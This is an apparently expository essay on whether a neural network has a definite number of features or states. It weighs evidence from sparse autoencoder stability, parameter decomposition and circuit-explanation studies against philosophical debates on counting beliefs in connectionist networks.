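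Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights as a control. The latents could again get high scores for their descriptions, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. SAEs on the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable group over a wide range of cosine cutoffs. Recurrence therefore distinguishes a trained network from a random one even when the descriptions may not. This supports using recurrence to check a dictionary, though it doesn't provide a count.

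### Partly random dictionaries

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds. A *frozen decoder* keeps its random starting directions while the encoder learns. A *frozen encoder* keeps its random starting rows while the thresholds and the decoder learn. A *soft-frozen decoder* can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

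The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. "Probing" is the accuracy of the single best latent at detecting a concept such as a profession or a language, where guessing gives 0.5. "Editing" measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity such as a city without altering others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
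|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 latents from each SAE and tested the descriptions. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The restricted SAEs had latents for future deadlines, measurements and quantities, and kindness, among others.

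No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' paper matches fully trained SAEs on every test, so their conclusion that the baselines match is too strong. The figures in their abstract come from whichever baseline did best on each test. The soft-frozen SAE matches fully trained SAEs on editing and descriptions, while the frozen decoder comes closest on probing. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, with only three seeds each.

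Some of the close results also reflect a weak test. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against the fully trained SAE's 0.527. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact with success at leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5.

The results on descriptions are harder to dismiss, but they also show that a latent's description can be accurate even when the direction it adds is not the network's direction for the concept described. A description covers when the latent fires, which depends on the encoder. In an SAE with a frozen decoder, a latent can learn to fire on a clear concept and still add a random direction.

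The soft-frozen SAE is not entirely random, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along something it learned. But two soft-frozen SAEs with independent starts would fail the test of recurrence almost completely. Even if two latents had learned exactly the same thing, their cosine would be about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, plus a little for chance overlap, which is well below a cutoff of 0.7. The two dictionaries could therefore have equally good descriptions without sharing a single latent at that cutoff.

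Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs also stay close to their random starting directions. In one JumpReLU SAE, most directions had hardly moved after 5% of training, although explained variance had already reached 0.80, close to its final value of 0.86. The finished GPT-2 SAEs in which about three quarters of latents recur can't have stayed that close, because their latents would not match if they had hardly moved from unrelated starting directions. SAEs that agree less may have stayed close.

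The same researchers tested SAEs on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them present at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3, although it explained about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered between 7% and 9%, mainly the most common ones, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

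### Labels and missed cases

Another weakness of descriptions is that they usually start from texts on which the latent fires. To look for cases that a latent misses, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated the latent and asked for ten similar ones. *Sensitivity* is the share of the new texts on which the latent fires. They didn't use a written description, so a poor one couldn't cause a low score.

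In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges who didn't know where the texts came from rated 79% of the missed texts as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating examples. So badly written texts did not cause most of the failures.

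About 94% of the interpretable latents fired on more than half of the new texts, so latents with good labels usually have reasonable coverage. But the test excluded rare latents and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. At a million latents, these two rules removed 79% of the sample. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Absorption would produce such a decline, but Tian and colleagues treat it as only one possible cause of low sensitivity.

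Perfect sensitivity wouldn't determine the right number of latents either. "Blue", "square" and "blue square" are all easy to describe, and a latent for each could fire on exactly the right inputs. We can use interpretability to rule out a latent that fires on an incoherent mixture of inputs, but not to choose between a dictionary of six clear latents and one of nine.

### Atoms

Hu and colleagues make the most direct claim to have found a language model's basic units, which they call *atoms*. They require an ideal set of atoms to reconstruct the activations (*faithfulness*) and to allow at most one sparse code for each activation (*stability*). They measure faithfulness by explained variance.

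For stability, let *K* be the largest number of units active at once and μ the largest absolute cosine between two different units, measured with their own definition of angle. Every sparse code is unique if

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}$$

This inequality is a stricter but easily checked version of the spark condition. A few unusual pairs or activations could make a whole dictionary fail, so the reported value is the largest share *q\** for which the inequality holds when the *q\** quantiles of similarity and sparsity replace the two maxima.

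Neurons score 100% for faithfulness but 0.5% for stability. The latents of public SAEs score 48.8% and 68.2%, respectively. JumpReLU SAEs that Hu and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B score 99.9% and 99.8%. The comparison with public SAEs is uneven because those were trained on activations from running text, while the new ones were trained on activations at the last token of names such as "Danielle Darrieux". ReLU SAEs trained for comparison on Gemma 2 2B scored lower on both measures, with 91% and 42% at layer 13, so the type of SAE affects whether the units qualify.

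Both dictionaries for the coloured shapes pass the two tests, so the same network has either six or nine ideal atoms. The six latents for colours and shapes are perpendicular, so μ is 0, and with two active at a time the limit on μ is 1/3. For the nine latents, μ is 0.5 (or 0.4 with the paper's definition of angle), but only one is active at a time, so the limit is 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly.

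A dictionary with a separate latent for every direction in which an activation points would also meet the criteria. It would be perfectly faithful and, because *K* = 1, perfectly stable. The trained SAEs, by contrast, use about eight or nine latents at a time.

"Stability" here refers to whether codes are unique once the dictionary is fixed, so a high score doesn't show that a second training run would find the same dictionary. The uniqueness theorem also requires all pairs of latents to stay within the limit, not just 99.8% of them. In a dictionary of 10,000 latents, the other 0.2% is about 100,000 pairs, so each latent would have around 20 partners above the limit on average.

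The paper's identifiability theorem rests on the argument that an SAE with the atoms in its decoder and matching weights in its encoder reconstructs the activations if the atoms are close enough to perpendicular. This makes the atoms one possible solution, but it doesn't rule out other dictionaries that work equally well. Hillar and Sommer's theorems do rule them out when their conditions hold.

Hu and colleagues infer that the amount of data determines how many atoms there are. At the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, they varied the number of activations and the size of the dictionary, and found that faithfulness was high only when the dictionary was large enough for the amount of data. Someone who believes the number is fixed could reply that more data only reveal more of a fixed set of atoms. If so, the required dictionary size should stop growing once the data cover the whole set. Such a ceiling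 would be much better evidence for atoms than a high score on either test.

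## Does the network's own use of its activations fix the number?

A dictionary of six latents and one of nine can describe the same coloured shapes equally well, but the rest of the network might use only one of the two divisions. This suggests that we could instead count two states as distinct if later layers treat them differently. The network would then determine the divisions between states, and an observer would only have to find them. Some philosophers distinguish mental states in much the same way, by what each state does.

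Suppose again that the activation for a blue square is the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction. A neuron in the next layer whose weights point along the "blue" direction responds to anything blue. A neuron whose weights point along the sum of the two directions gets 2 for a blue square, 1 for a blue circle or a red square, and 0 for a red circle, so with a threshold of 1.5 it responds only to blue squares. If there are three colours and three shapes, a layer with one neuron for each colour and one for each shape uses six states, while a layer with one neuron for each combination uses nine, even though both layers receive the same activations.

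The proposal can tell these two networks apart, which no test of the activations alone could do. But it doesn't always give one number. A layer could contain neurons for single properties as well as for combinations, which would make 15 states, and two later layers could divide the same activations differently.

The proposal also needs a tolerance. Later layers respond gradually, so almost any change to an activation changes the output a little, and counting every such change would give infinitely many states. Ignoring changes below a certain size creates the same problem as cosine cutoffs, because A and B may have nearly the same effect on the output, and so may B and C, even though the effects of A and C differ by more than the tolerance. The number of states therefore depends on the tolerance wherever the response changes smoothly. This problem disappears if the response has clear steps,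 as Gupta and colleagues found around the weekday ring, where a wide range of tolerances would give seven states.

### Removing latents and watching the output

Removing a latent can show whether later layers use it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents harms GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. A single unstable latent fires less often than a stable one, but the larger unstable sets still fired about 1.6 times as often in total. Stable latents therefore affect the output more each time they fire.

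Part of the reason is probably that stable latents are stronger, since very high values are more common among them. Training also rewards an SAE most for reconstructing the large parts of an activation accurately. Large contributions may therefore recur more reliably and matter more to the output even if they are not the network's own units.

Removing many unstable latents still made the predictions somewhat worse, so later layers respond to at least some of them. Anyone who leaves them out of the count has to decide how small an effect to ignore. The experiment also averages over random sets of latents, so a few unstable ones could have large effects without changing the result much.

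### Training on the network's output

Researchers can also train an SAE based on how the network uses its activations. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this with *end-to-end* SAEs in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. The SAE's output replaces the activation, the rest of the network runs as usual, and the loss measures how much the final predictions change, not how well the SAE reconstructs the activation. In a variant, the loss also measures how much the activations of all later layers change.

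They compared both designs with ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 small, starting each with 46,080 latents. The table shows results for layer 6. A latent counts as in use if it fired at least once in 500,000 tokens. The last column shows how much the model's prediction loss rose from its normal value of 3.14.

| What the SAE must preserve | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
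| Activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Activation | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output | 39.7 | 25,000 | 0.099 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

When both SAEs raise prediction loss by about 0.145, the one trained on the output uses 22,000 latents and the ordinary one uses 26,000. This suggests that ordinary SAEs use some latents for structure that later layers hardly use. Braun and colleagues found one such direction, which the ordinary SAE represented faithfully although it had little effect on the output. But when both SAEs have an L0 of about 40, the one trained on the output uses more latents, 25,000 compared with 21,000. They also report that a higher learning rate reduces the number of latents in use for every design, up to a point with almost no loss of performance.

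SAEs trained only to preserve the network's output also learned quite different latents from different seeds. They reconstructed the later activations poorly, so the altered activations must have led to similar predictions by a different route through the network. There seem to be many such routes, each with its own set of latents. When the SAEs also had to preserve the later activations, two seeds again produced similar latents.

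So an SAE trained only to preserve the output doesn't learn a reproducible list of features. Training it to preserve later activations as well makes the list more reproducible, but partly brings back the problem that end-to-end training was meant to solve. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE may then learn features that matter less to the output because they help to reconstruct a later layer.

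### Stable effects in physics networks

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, claim that a latent's effects can be stable even when the latents are not. They trained three small networks to solve each of six differential equations, such as the heat equation, and then trained three SAEs with 512 latents on each network's 128-dimensional activations. After one-to-one matching, latents from different SAE seeds had an average cosine similarity of only 0.35. A rough calculation gives about 0.25 for random directions.

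To measure a latent's effect, the researchers subtracted its contribution from the original activation and mapped where in space and time the network's solution changed. On average, 80% of the change fell within 32% of the map for SAE latents and within 59% for principal components. They concluded that this concentration is a property of the network and doesn't depend on the particular SAE.

However, their experiment doesn't test this. They compared effects across seeds of the physics network, using just one SAE for each network, so they never checked whether a second SAE would give the same result. The layer they chose also makes the result less informative. It is the last layer before the output, and the output is a weighted sum of its values. If latent *k* has the value *zₖ* at position *x* and time *t*, and its decoder direction is *dₖ*, then removing it changes the solution by

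$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\,\bigl(W_{\text{out}}\,d_k\bigr)$$

where *W*ₒᵤₜ holds the output weights. The part in brackets is the same everywhere, so the change is concentrated exactly where the latent fires. Almost any other decoder direction would give the same degree of concentration. The measure therefore describes when the latent fires, which depends on the SAE's encoder, and says very little about how the network uses the activation.

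### Dividing the weights

The weights determine how the network uses its activations, and they stay the same for every input. Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, who both worked on end-to-end SAEs, have since helped develop *parameter decomposition*, which divides the weights instead of the activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues for this approach on the grounds that activation-based methods have not produced a canonical way to divide a model into reusable mechanisms, and that if training encodes the mechanisms in the weights, it is natural to look for them there.

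Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, divided a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Training makes each component as simple as possible and keeps the number needed for any one input as small as possible. Every component was as large as the whole network, so the method needed too much memory for anything but toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the unit smaller. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of *rank-one* pieces:

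$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

A piece measures how far the activation points along one direction, *v*, and writes that amount along another direction, *u*.

A matrix can be decomposed in many ways. For example, a matrix that copies a two-dimensional input can be split into two pieces that each copy the component along one axis, or two pieces that each copy the component along one diagonal. If every input lies along one of the axes, each input needs only one of the axis pieces but both of the diagonal pieces. Minimizing the number of pieces used per input therefore selects the axes.

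This preference alone would still allow something like feature splitting. Suppose the inputs to the same matrix have length 1 and point in three directions, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. We could split the matrix into three pieces, each copying one of these directions, plus a remainder that makes the total equal the original matrix. Each input then seems to need just one piece. For example, the first piece alone returns (1, 0) for the input (1, 0).

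*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a stricter test, in which the output must stay right when any combination of the pieces marked as unneeded is partly or fully switched on. In the example, switching on the 60-degree piece adds (0.25, 0.43) to the output, so that piece fails the test. Checking every combination is impossible, so the paper's method, VPD, tries random combinations and also searches for the most damaging ones. SAEs aren't tested this way, because their inactive latents contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

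They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces available, 9,972 stayed in use, and about 205 were needed for each token. When they varied the number available from about 19,500 to 155,600 (half to four times the original), the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and accuracy hardly changed. They also trained *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Enlarging the transcoders' dictionaries from about 4,000 latents to 32,000 raised the number in use almost in proportion.

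This plateau is the best evidence so far that a language model itself might fix a number. The four VPD runs had different numbers of pieces, so they can't have started from the same weights. The total therefore doesn't seem to depend much on the starting point either. But equal totals don't show that the runs found the same pieces.

### What the plateau depends on

The main run had 9,972 pieces in use, 40 to 50% more than the comparison run with the same number of available pieces. The definitions of "in use" differ slightly, since a piece qualified in the main run if its average importance was above one in a million, and in the comparison if it activated at least once per million tokens. Whether or not that explains the gap, the exact total depends on more than the model.

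The loss function also affects what counts as one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the activation pointed strongly along *v* or strongly against it. They give a theoretical example in which a network contains 64 small circuits, but the circuits in each group of eight add up to a single rank-one matrix. The preference for few pieces per input doesn't push the method to separate the circuits in a group, so it could find only eight pieces. To encourage it to find all 64, they add a penalty on pieces that many inputs need, though they say they aren't confident that this is the best measure of simplicity.

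The strictness of the test also matters. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of supposedly unneeded pieces, the model's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original ones (zero would mean identical predictions). After 320 steps, the divergence was 40, so some combinations change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every possible attack, because a strong enough search can exploit random interference between unused parts. They suggest that it should be robust to the changes researchers would realistically want to make. That standard is sensible for a tool, but it means that the researchers' purposes partly determine which pieces count as needed.

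VPD also allows some error. Using only the pieces with an importance above zero, at full strength, raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. A stricter limit on the loss might require more pieces.

The pieces are also not yet whole mechanisms, because each belongs to one matrix and a mechanism may need several. An optional step groups the pieces into larger components, and a setting called α controls the trade-off between fewer components and simpler ones. α was not tuned carefully, because most pieces were already interpretable without grouping. The plateau is therefore in the number of rank-one pieces, and the number of components would still depend on α.

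Even a firm count of pieces wouldn't give us the number of states. In one attention layer of the model, the query, key and value matrices all read the same activations, but the query matrix has 15 pieces in use, the key matrix has 48, and the value matrix has 226. Adding these numbers together would count a state more than once if several pieces read it. Keeping them separate gives three counts for the same activations. The number therefore depends on how the activations are read, as it did with the coloured shapes, although here parts of the network itself do the reading.

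### Many explanations of one small network

The main objection to this approach is that several incompatible accounts of a network can pass the same causal tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such accounts in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

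They first searched for *circuits*, parts of the network that still give the right answer for every input when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value fits the neuron's activity. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

For counting states, this total exaggerates the problem. The interpretations of one circuit label the same neurons differently, with one gate for each neuron, so they differ in what the states mean but not in how many there are. The 85 circuits are a bigger problem, because circuits can contain different numbers of neurons. Choosing the smallest circuit could settle the number, but Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a different explanation. In their experiments,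 simplicity didn't narrow the explanations to one either.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for its intermediate values in the network. One algorithm for XOR computes "at least one input is true" and "not both are true", then checks that both hold. Another computes "only the first is true" and "only the second is true", then checks that either holds. To test whether a group of neurons carries one of these values, researchers replace the group's activity with its activity from another input and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms, and 159 ways of matching them to the network passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

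The test becomes much weaker if we put no limit on how an algorithm's values may correspond to activations. For example, we can take "at least one is true" from an input where both are false, and "not both are true" from an input where both are true. Both values are then false, so the algorithm predicts the output "false". No real input produces this pair of values, but a lookup table can assign the pair to any activation from which the network outputs "false". If the activations for different inputs are distinct, such a table can make the network match any algorithm that computes the right answers. That algorithm can have two intermediate values or twenty, so passing the test is no longer evidence about the number of states.

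### Replies to the objection

One remedy is to limit the correspondence. Counting states by how the network uses them might provide a limit that doesn't come from the observer, because the next layer begins by multiplying the activation by a matrix and so can't apply an arbitrary lookup table. But several layers together can compute much more complicated functions than one layer can, so the limit depends on how many later layers we include. Even a strict limit may not be enough. Méloux and colleagues matched each intermediate value to its own group of neurons, which is much more restrictive than a lookup table, and still found 159 matches.

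Another reply is that the explanations describe the network at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of abstraction, so it can't be unique, and that this dependence is necessary for any useful account of when two interpretations are equivalent. A network would then have one number of states at one level and another number at a finer level. This reply is reasonable when explanations differ in detail, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between the two XOR algorithms, because each has two intermediate values and neither is a more detailed version of the other.

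The networks in these experiments may also be too simple to tell us much about language models. A network that computes only XOR has just four basic inputs on which explanations could disagree. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But when they increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Language models are larger and also do far more, so their size would suggest more explanations, while their range of tasks would suggest fewer. In a somewhat larger network trained to recognise handwritten zeros and ones, the last few layers alone still had 3,209 valid circuits.

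One could also accept that there are many explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may be good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the same system differently but make the same predictions. Usefulness can justify interpretability methods, but it gives a single count only if all the useful explanations happen to agree on one.

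A more promising reply is that the circuit test is too easy to pass. It removes everything outside the circuit, whereas VPD requires the output to stay correct whichever of the supposedly unneeded parts are left in. A circuit that works alone could fail this stricter test if leaving in just one of the excluded parts makes the output wrong, so the stricter test might rule out many of the 85 circuits.

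The stricter test wouldn't rule out all ambiguity, however. Suppose a network contains two copies of the same mechanism, and either is enough to produce the full output. The network could be explained as needing the first copy or as needing the second. Both explanations pass the test, because adding the spare copy changes nothing. Under either explanation the network needs one copy, but whether it has one such state or two depends on whether the spare counts.

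## How have philosophers counted the states of a mind or a network?

In everyday life we count beliefs as separate things. We say that someone had two reasons for going to the office, or forgot one thing and remembered everything else. Around 1990, philosophers began to argue over whether anything in a neural network could be counted this way, because the networks of the time stored many facts in the same few weights.

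### Sixteen propositions or seventeen

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that some networks contain nothing that could be a single belief. They started from our ordinary idea that a belief is a state separate from other beliefs, has a content such as "dogs have fur", and helps to cause other beliefs and behaviour. They called this idea *propositional modularity*.

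We can gain or lose beliefs one at a time, which is one sign that they are separate. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Another sign is that a belief can be active on one occasion and inactive on the next. Suppose a butler claims that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train isn't running, and either belief is enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. We ordinarily assume there is a fact about whether Clouseau used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

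Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which gave it 73 adjustable numbers (68 weights and five offsets). Each input was a sentence such as "dogs have fur" or "fish have fleas", coded as a string of 16 zeros and ones. They trained the network on 16 sentences until its output was above 0.9 for the ten true sentences and below 0.1 for the six false ones. They trained a second network, Network B, in the same way on those 16 sentences and a seventeenth, "fish have eggs".

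In Network A, every answer depends on many weights, and every weight affects many answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no part of the network is the belief that dogs have fur, and that it makes no sense to ask whether that belief played a role in a particular answer. Network B isn't Network A with one part added, because the two differ throughout.

Ramsey and colleagues also note that psychologists generalise about people who believe that dogs have fur, which assumes that these people have something psychological in common. They argue that the countless networks that could store the information that dogs have fur have nothing relevant in common that we could describe in terms of units and weights.

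They conclude that if human memory works like Network A, and if the network models thought itself and not just the mechanism that implements it, then there are no beliefs, just as there is no caloric, the fluid people once identified with heat. They admit that the step from those premises to the nonexistence of beliefs is a judgment call, since Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concluded that Ptolemy's planets didn't exist.

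The codes for the sentences make Network A a weaker example than it seems. "Fish have eggs" switches on two input units that none of the other 16 sentences uses, so changing the eight weights from these units to the hidden layer has no effect on the other 16 answers. We could therefore add the seventeenth answer by setting only these eight weights, so that "fish have eggs" produces the same hidden values as "fish have scales", which Network A already classifies as true. Training spread the change across the network, but the design didn't require it.

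A single rule also covers all 16 sentences. The codes for fur, paws, fleas and legs contain at least four ones, while those for scales, fins and gills contain two. A sentence is true if it pairs a mammal with a code from the first group or fish with a code from the second. Network A gave the right answers for two sentences outside its training, "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", and the rule gives the same answers. If the network learned this rule, it stores one regularity instead of 16 facts, and we shouldn't expect to find 16 parts. Failing to find a part for each item on a list may therefore only mean that the list doesn't match what the network stores. Ramsey and colleagues built the network only as a toy illustration, so the rule doesn't refute their argument about larger networks.

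Ramsey and colleagues also concede that a network could store propositions separately in some unnoticed way, and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument. They leave it to their critics to show that this is likely. The pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found in a small language model's weights offer some support for the possibility, since most of them are inactive on any one token. But these pieces are not propositions, and storing one fact may take several of them.

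### Patterns, dispositions and regions

Some critics looked for beliefs in the activations instead of the weights. When Network A is given "dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each sentence has its own point, so Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, among others, suggested that the point could be the belief.

Ramsey and colleagues reply that activations are too brief to be beliefs. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they weren't thinking about it. Network A has the pattern for "dogs have fur" only while it processes that sentence, and it can have only one pattern at a time. This also limits what an SAE can count, because an SAE reads activations. It can find what a model represents while processing some text, but not information stored in the weights that the text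 doesn't activate.

Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that the belief might be the network's disposition to produce the pattern. A disposition does last, as a sugar cube stays soluble when no water is nearby. But Ramsey and colleagues answer that Network A's dispositions are not separate causes. The network is disposed to respond one way to a sentence about trains and another way to a sentence about hotels, and nothing determines whether either disposition contributed to its response to a sentence about butlers.

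In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), Paul Smolensky held instead that a network's units stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. The title of his 1991 reply, *On the projectable predicates of connectionist psychology: A case for belief*, refers to the second argument, that networks with the same belief have nothing relevant in common.

It is easy to define something that they have in common. If we treat the 73 numbers as the coordinates of a point, every network with this design is one point in a 73-dimensional space. The networks that give an output above 0.9 for "dogs have fur" fill a region of that space. If there were no hidden layer, the region would have a simple shape. With *w* for the weights, *b* for the offset and *x* for the coded sentence, it would contain every network for which

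$$w \cdot x + b > c$$

where *c* is the value at which the output reaches 0.9. This is everything on one side of a flat boundary. With a hidden layer, the boundary can be much more complicated.

Network A lies in the regions for all ten of its true sentences at once. Counting these regions amounts to counting the network's answers, because an answer defines each region. A region is also not a part of the network that could be active at some times and idle at others.

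Andy Clark, in *Connectionist minds* (1990), looks for features that networks share at a higher level than units and weights. Two networks with different weights can sort their inputs into the same groups, and a psychologist could generalise about those networks. Clark also gives up propositional modularity but insists that a single belief can be a cause even if it shares all its weights with others. He calls this position "dog-legged realism", and Stich later replied to it.

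Defending a position like Clark's requires a way to tell which belief caused an answer. One test is whether the answer would have been different without the belief, but this fails for Clouseau. If he hadn't known that the hotel was closed, he would have reached the same conclusion from the train, and vice versa, so by this test neither belief mattered. Ramsey and colleagues describe a similar case in which Alice goes to her office to talk to her assistant, but would have gone anyway to send some e-mail. A network with a spare copy of a mechanism raises the same problem.

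Stich and Ted Warfield answered both critics in *Reply to Clark and Smolensky* (1991). The original argument already contains an answer to both proposals. A region of weights or a group of inputs can accurately describe what a network stores without having an effect in one case and not in another. That rules them out as beliefs only for someone who thinks beliefs must be able to do this.

Haybron (2000), in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, argues that any problem with counting a network's stored states comes from *superposed* storage, not *distributed* storage. Storage is distributed if each item is spread over many weights, and superposed if different items share the same weights. Suppose a network stores ten facts, each spread over 100 weights that no other fact uses. The storage is distributed, but we can still count ten separate states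 and switch them off one by one. Counting becomes a problem only when the facts share weights.

### Clusters as vehicles

Even if a network has no beliefs, it may have other states that represent something. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of Clark's work, Stich (1994) asks which parts of a network represent something and considers the hidden units' activations as a candidate. But Network A produces a slightly different activation for each input, so counting activations would come close to counting inputs.

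Philosophers call the state that carries a content the *vehicle* of that content. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, argues that we should say explicitly what kind of thing the vehicles in a network are. He proposes that in some networks they are *clusters* of activations in a hidden layer. Two slightly different activations in the same cluster then count as the same vehicle.

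To see what determines the number of clusters, suppose Network A did learn the rule about mammals and fish, and its activations fall into four tight groups. The table gives invented centres of these groups for only two of the hidden units.

| Sentences in the group | Centre | Output |
|---|---:|---|
| Mammals with mammal properties | (0.9, 0.6) | true |
| Fish with fish properties | (0.9, 0.9) | true |
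| Mammals with fish properties | (0.1, 0.1) | false |
| Fish with mammal properties | (0.1, 0.5) | false |

A simple clustering method merges two groups if the distance between them is below a cutoff. The two "true" groups are 0.3 apart, the two "false" groups are 0.4 apart, and every "true" group is at least 0.8 from every "false" one. A cutoff of 0.2 gives four clusters, 0.35 gives three, 0.6 gives two, and 0.9 gives one. We can't determine which cutoff to use from the geometry alone.

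Shea also requires that the rest of the network respond to which cluster an activation falls in, and that this help explain how the network succeeds at its task. In 2007 he was mainly interested in networks that classify new examples correctly. Such a network can succeed because a new example falls into the same cluster as training examples, and the later layers process it in the same way. He developed this idea into a general theory in his 2018 book, *Representation in Cognitive Science*.

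This functional condition rules out some of the cutoffs. The output unit of Network A uses only the first coordinate, so it treats the two "true" groups alike and the two "false" groups alike. By this standard there are two vehicles, and a cutoff that gives three is wrong. But if we added a second output unit that reported whether the sentence was about fish, each of the four groups would have a different effect on the output, and the number of vehicles would rise from two to four even though the activations stayed the same.

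The geometric condition is needed too. If the activations were spread evenly, the output unit would still give "true" for some and "false" for others, but the hidden layer would have no boundaries between vehicles. Shea's proposal gives the clearest count when the activations have gaps and the later layers respond differently on either side of each gap. The weekday ring in Llama 3.1 8B comes close to this, but temperature may not if the model represents it along a continuous curve.

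Clusters don't resolve Ramsey and colleagues' objection about lasting beliefs, because an activation falls in a cluster only while the network is processing an input. But Shea aims to show that networks have representations at all, and a representation can be brief.

### Maps and the bogus plural

Another way to answer Ramsey and colleagues is to deny that common sense requires separate beliefs. Egan (1995) does this in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, arguing for a minimal reading of common-sense psychology. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, goes further and questions whether "beliefs" is a real plural.

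Lewis contrasts a page of sentences with a map. Collingwood and Fitzroy are neighbouring suburbs of Melbourne. If a page contains the sentence "Collingwood is east of Fitzroy", we can cut out a piece with that content and no more. Any piece of a map that shows Collingwood to the east of Fitzroy also shows their shared border, the street that runs along it, and something about their size and shape. For Lewis, mental representation is like language to the extent that each part of the content belongs to a part of the representation.

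A map therefore has content without having a definite number of contentful parts. Suppose a map shows ten towns at different distances from west to east. Any two towns give one fact about which is further east, so the map contains

$$\frac{10 \times 9}{2} = 45$$

such facts. It doesn't have 45 pieces that each carry one of them. Moving a single town from one end to the other changes nine facts at once, and there is often no way to change just one. For instance, we can't reverse the order of the first and third towns while keeping the second between them in the original order. We could count the ten labels on the map, but a label alone doesn't say where anything is.

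If our minds contain something like a map, Lewis says, then we have beliefs "the way you have the blues, or the mumps, or the shivers", which are plural nouns that don't name things we can count. He adds that a hologram is even less like a page of writing than a map is. When we break up a hologram of a map, each piece still shows the whole arrangement of suburbs, only less sharply. He puts connectionist networks in the same class as holograms.

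Lewis leaves open whether the plural is bogus, because he thinks the answer depends on how the mind works, which common sense doesn't settle. Shivers might turn out to be countable after all. Suppose each firing of a control neuron sets off four seconds of shivering, and the neuron fires every two seconds. The shivering would seem continuous, but it would consist of overlapping shivers that we could count by recording the neuron. Overlapping units can therefore be counted if we can find the mechanism that produces each one, which is hopeful for anyone trying to separate overlapping features in a network.

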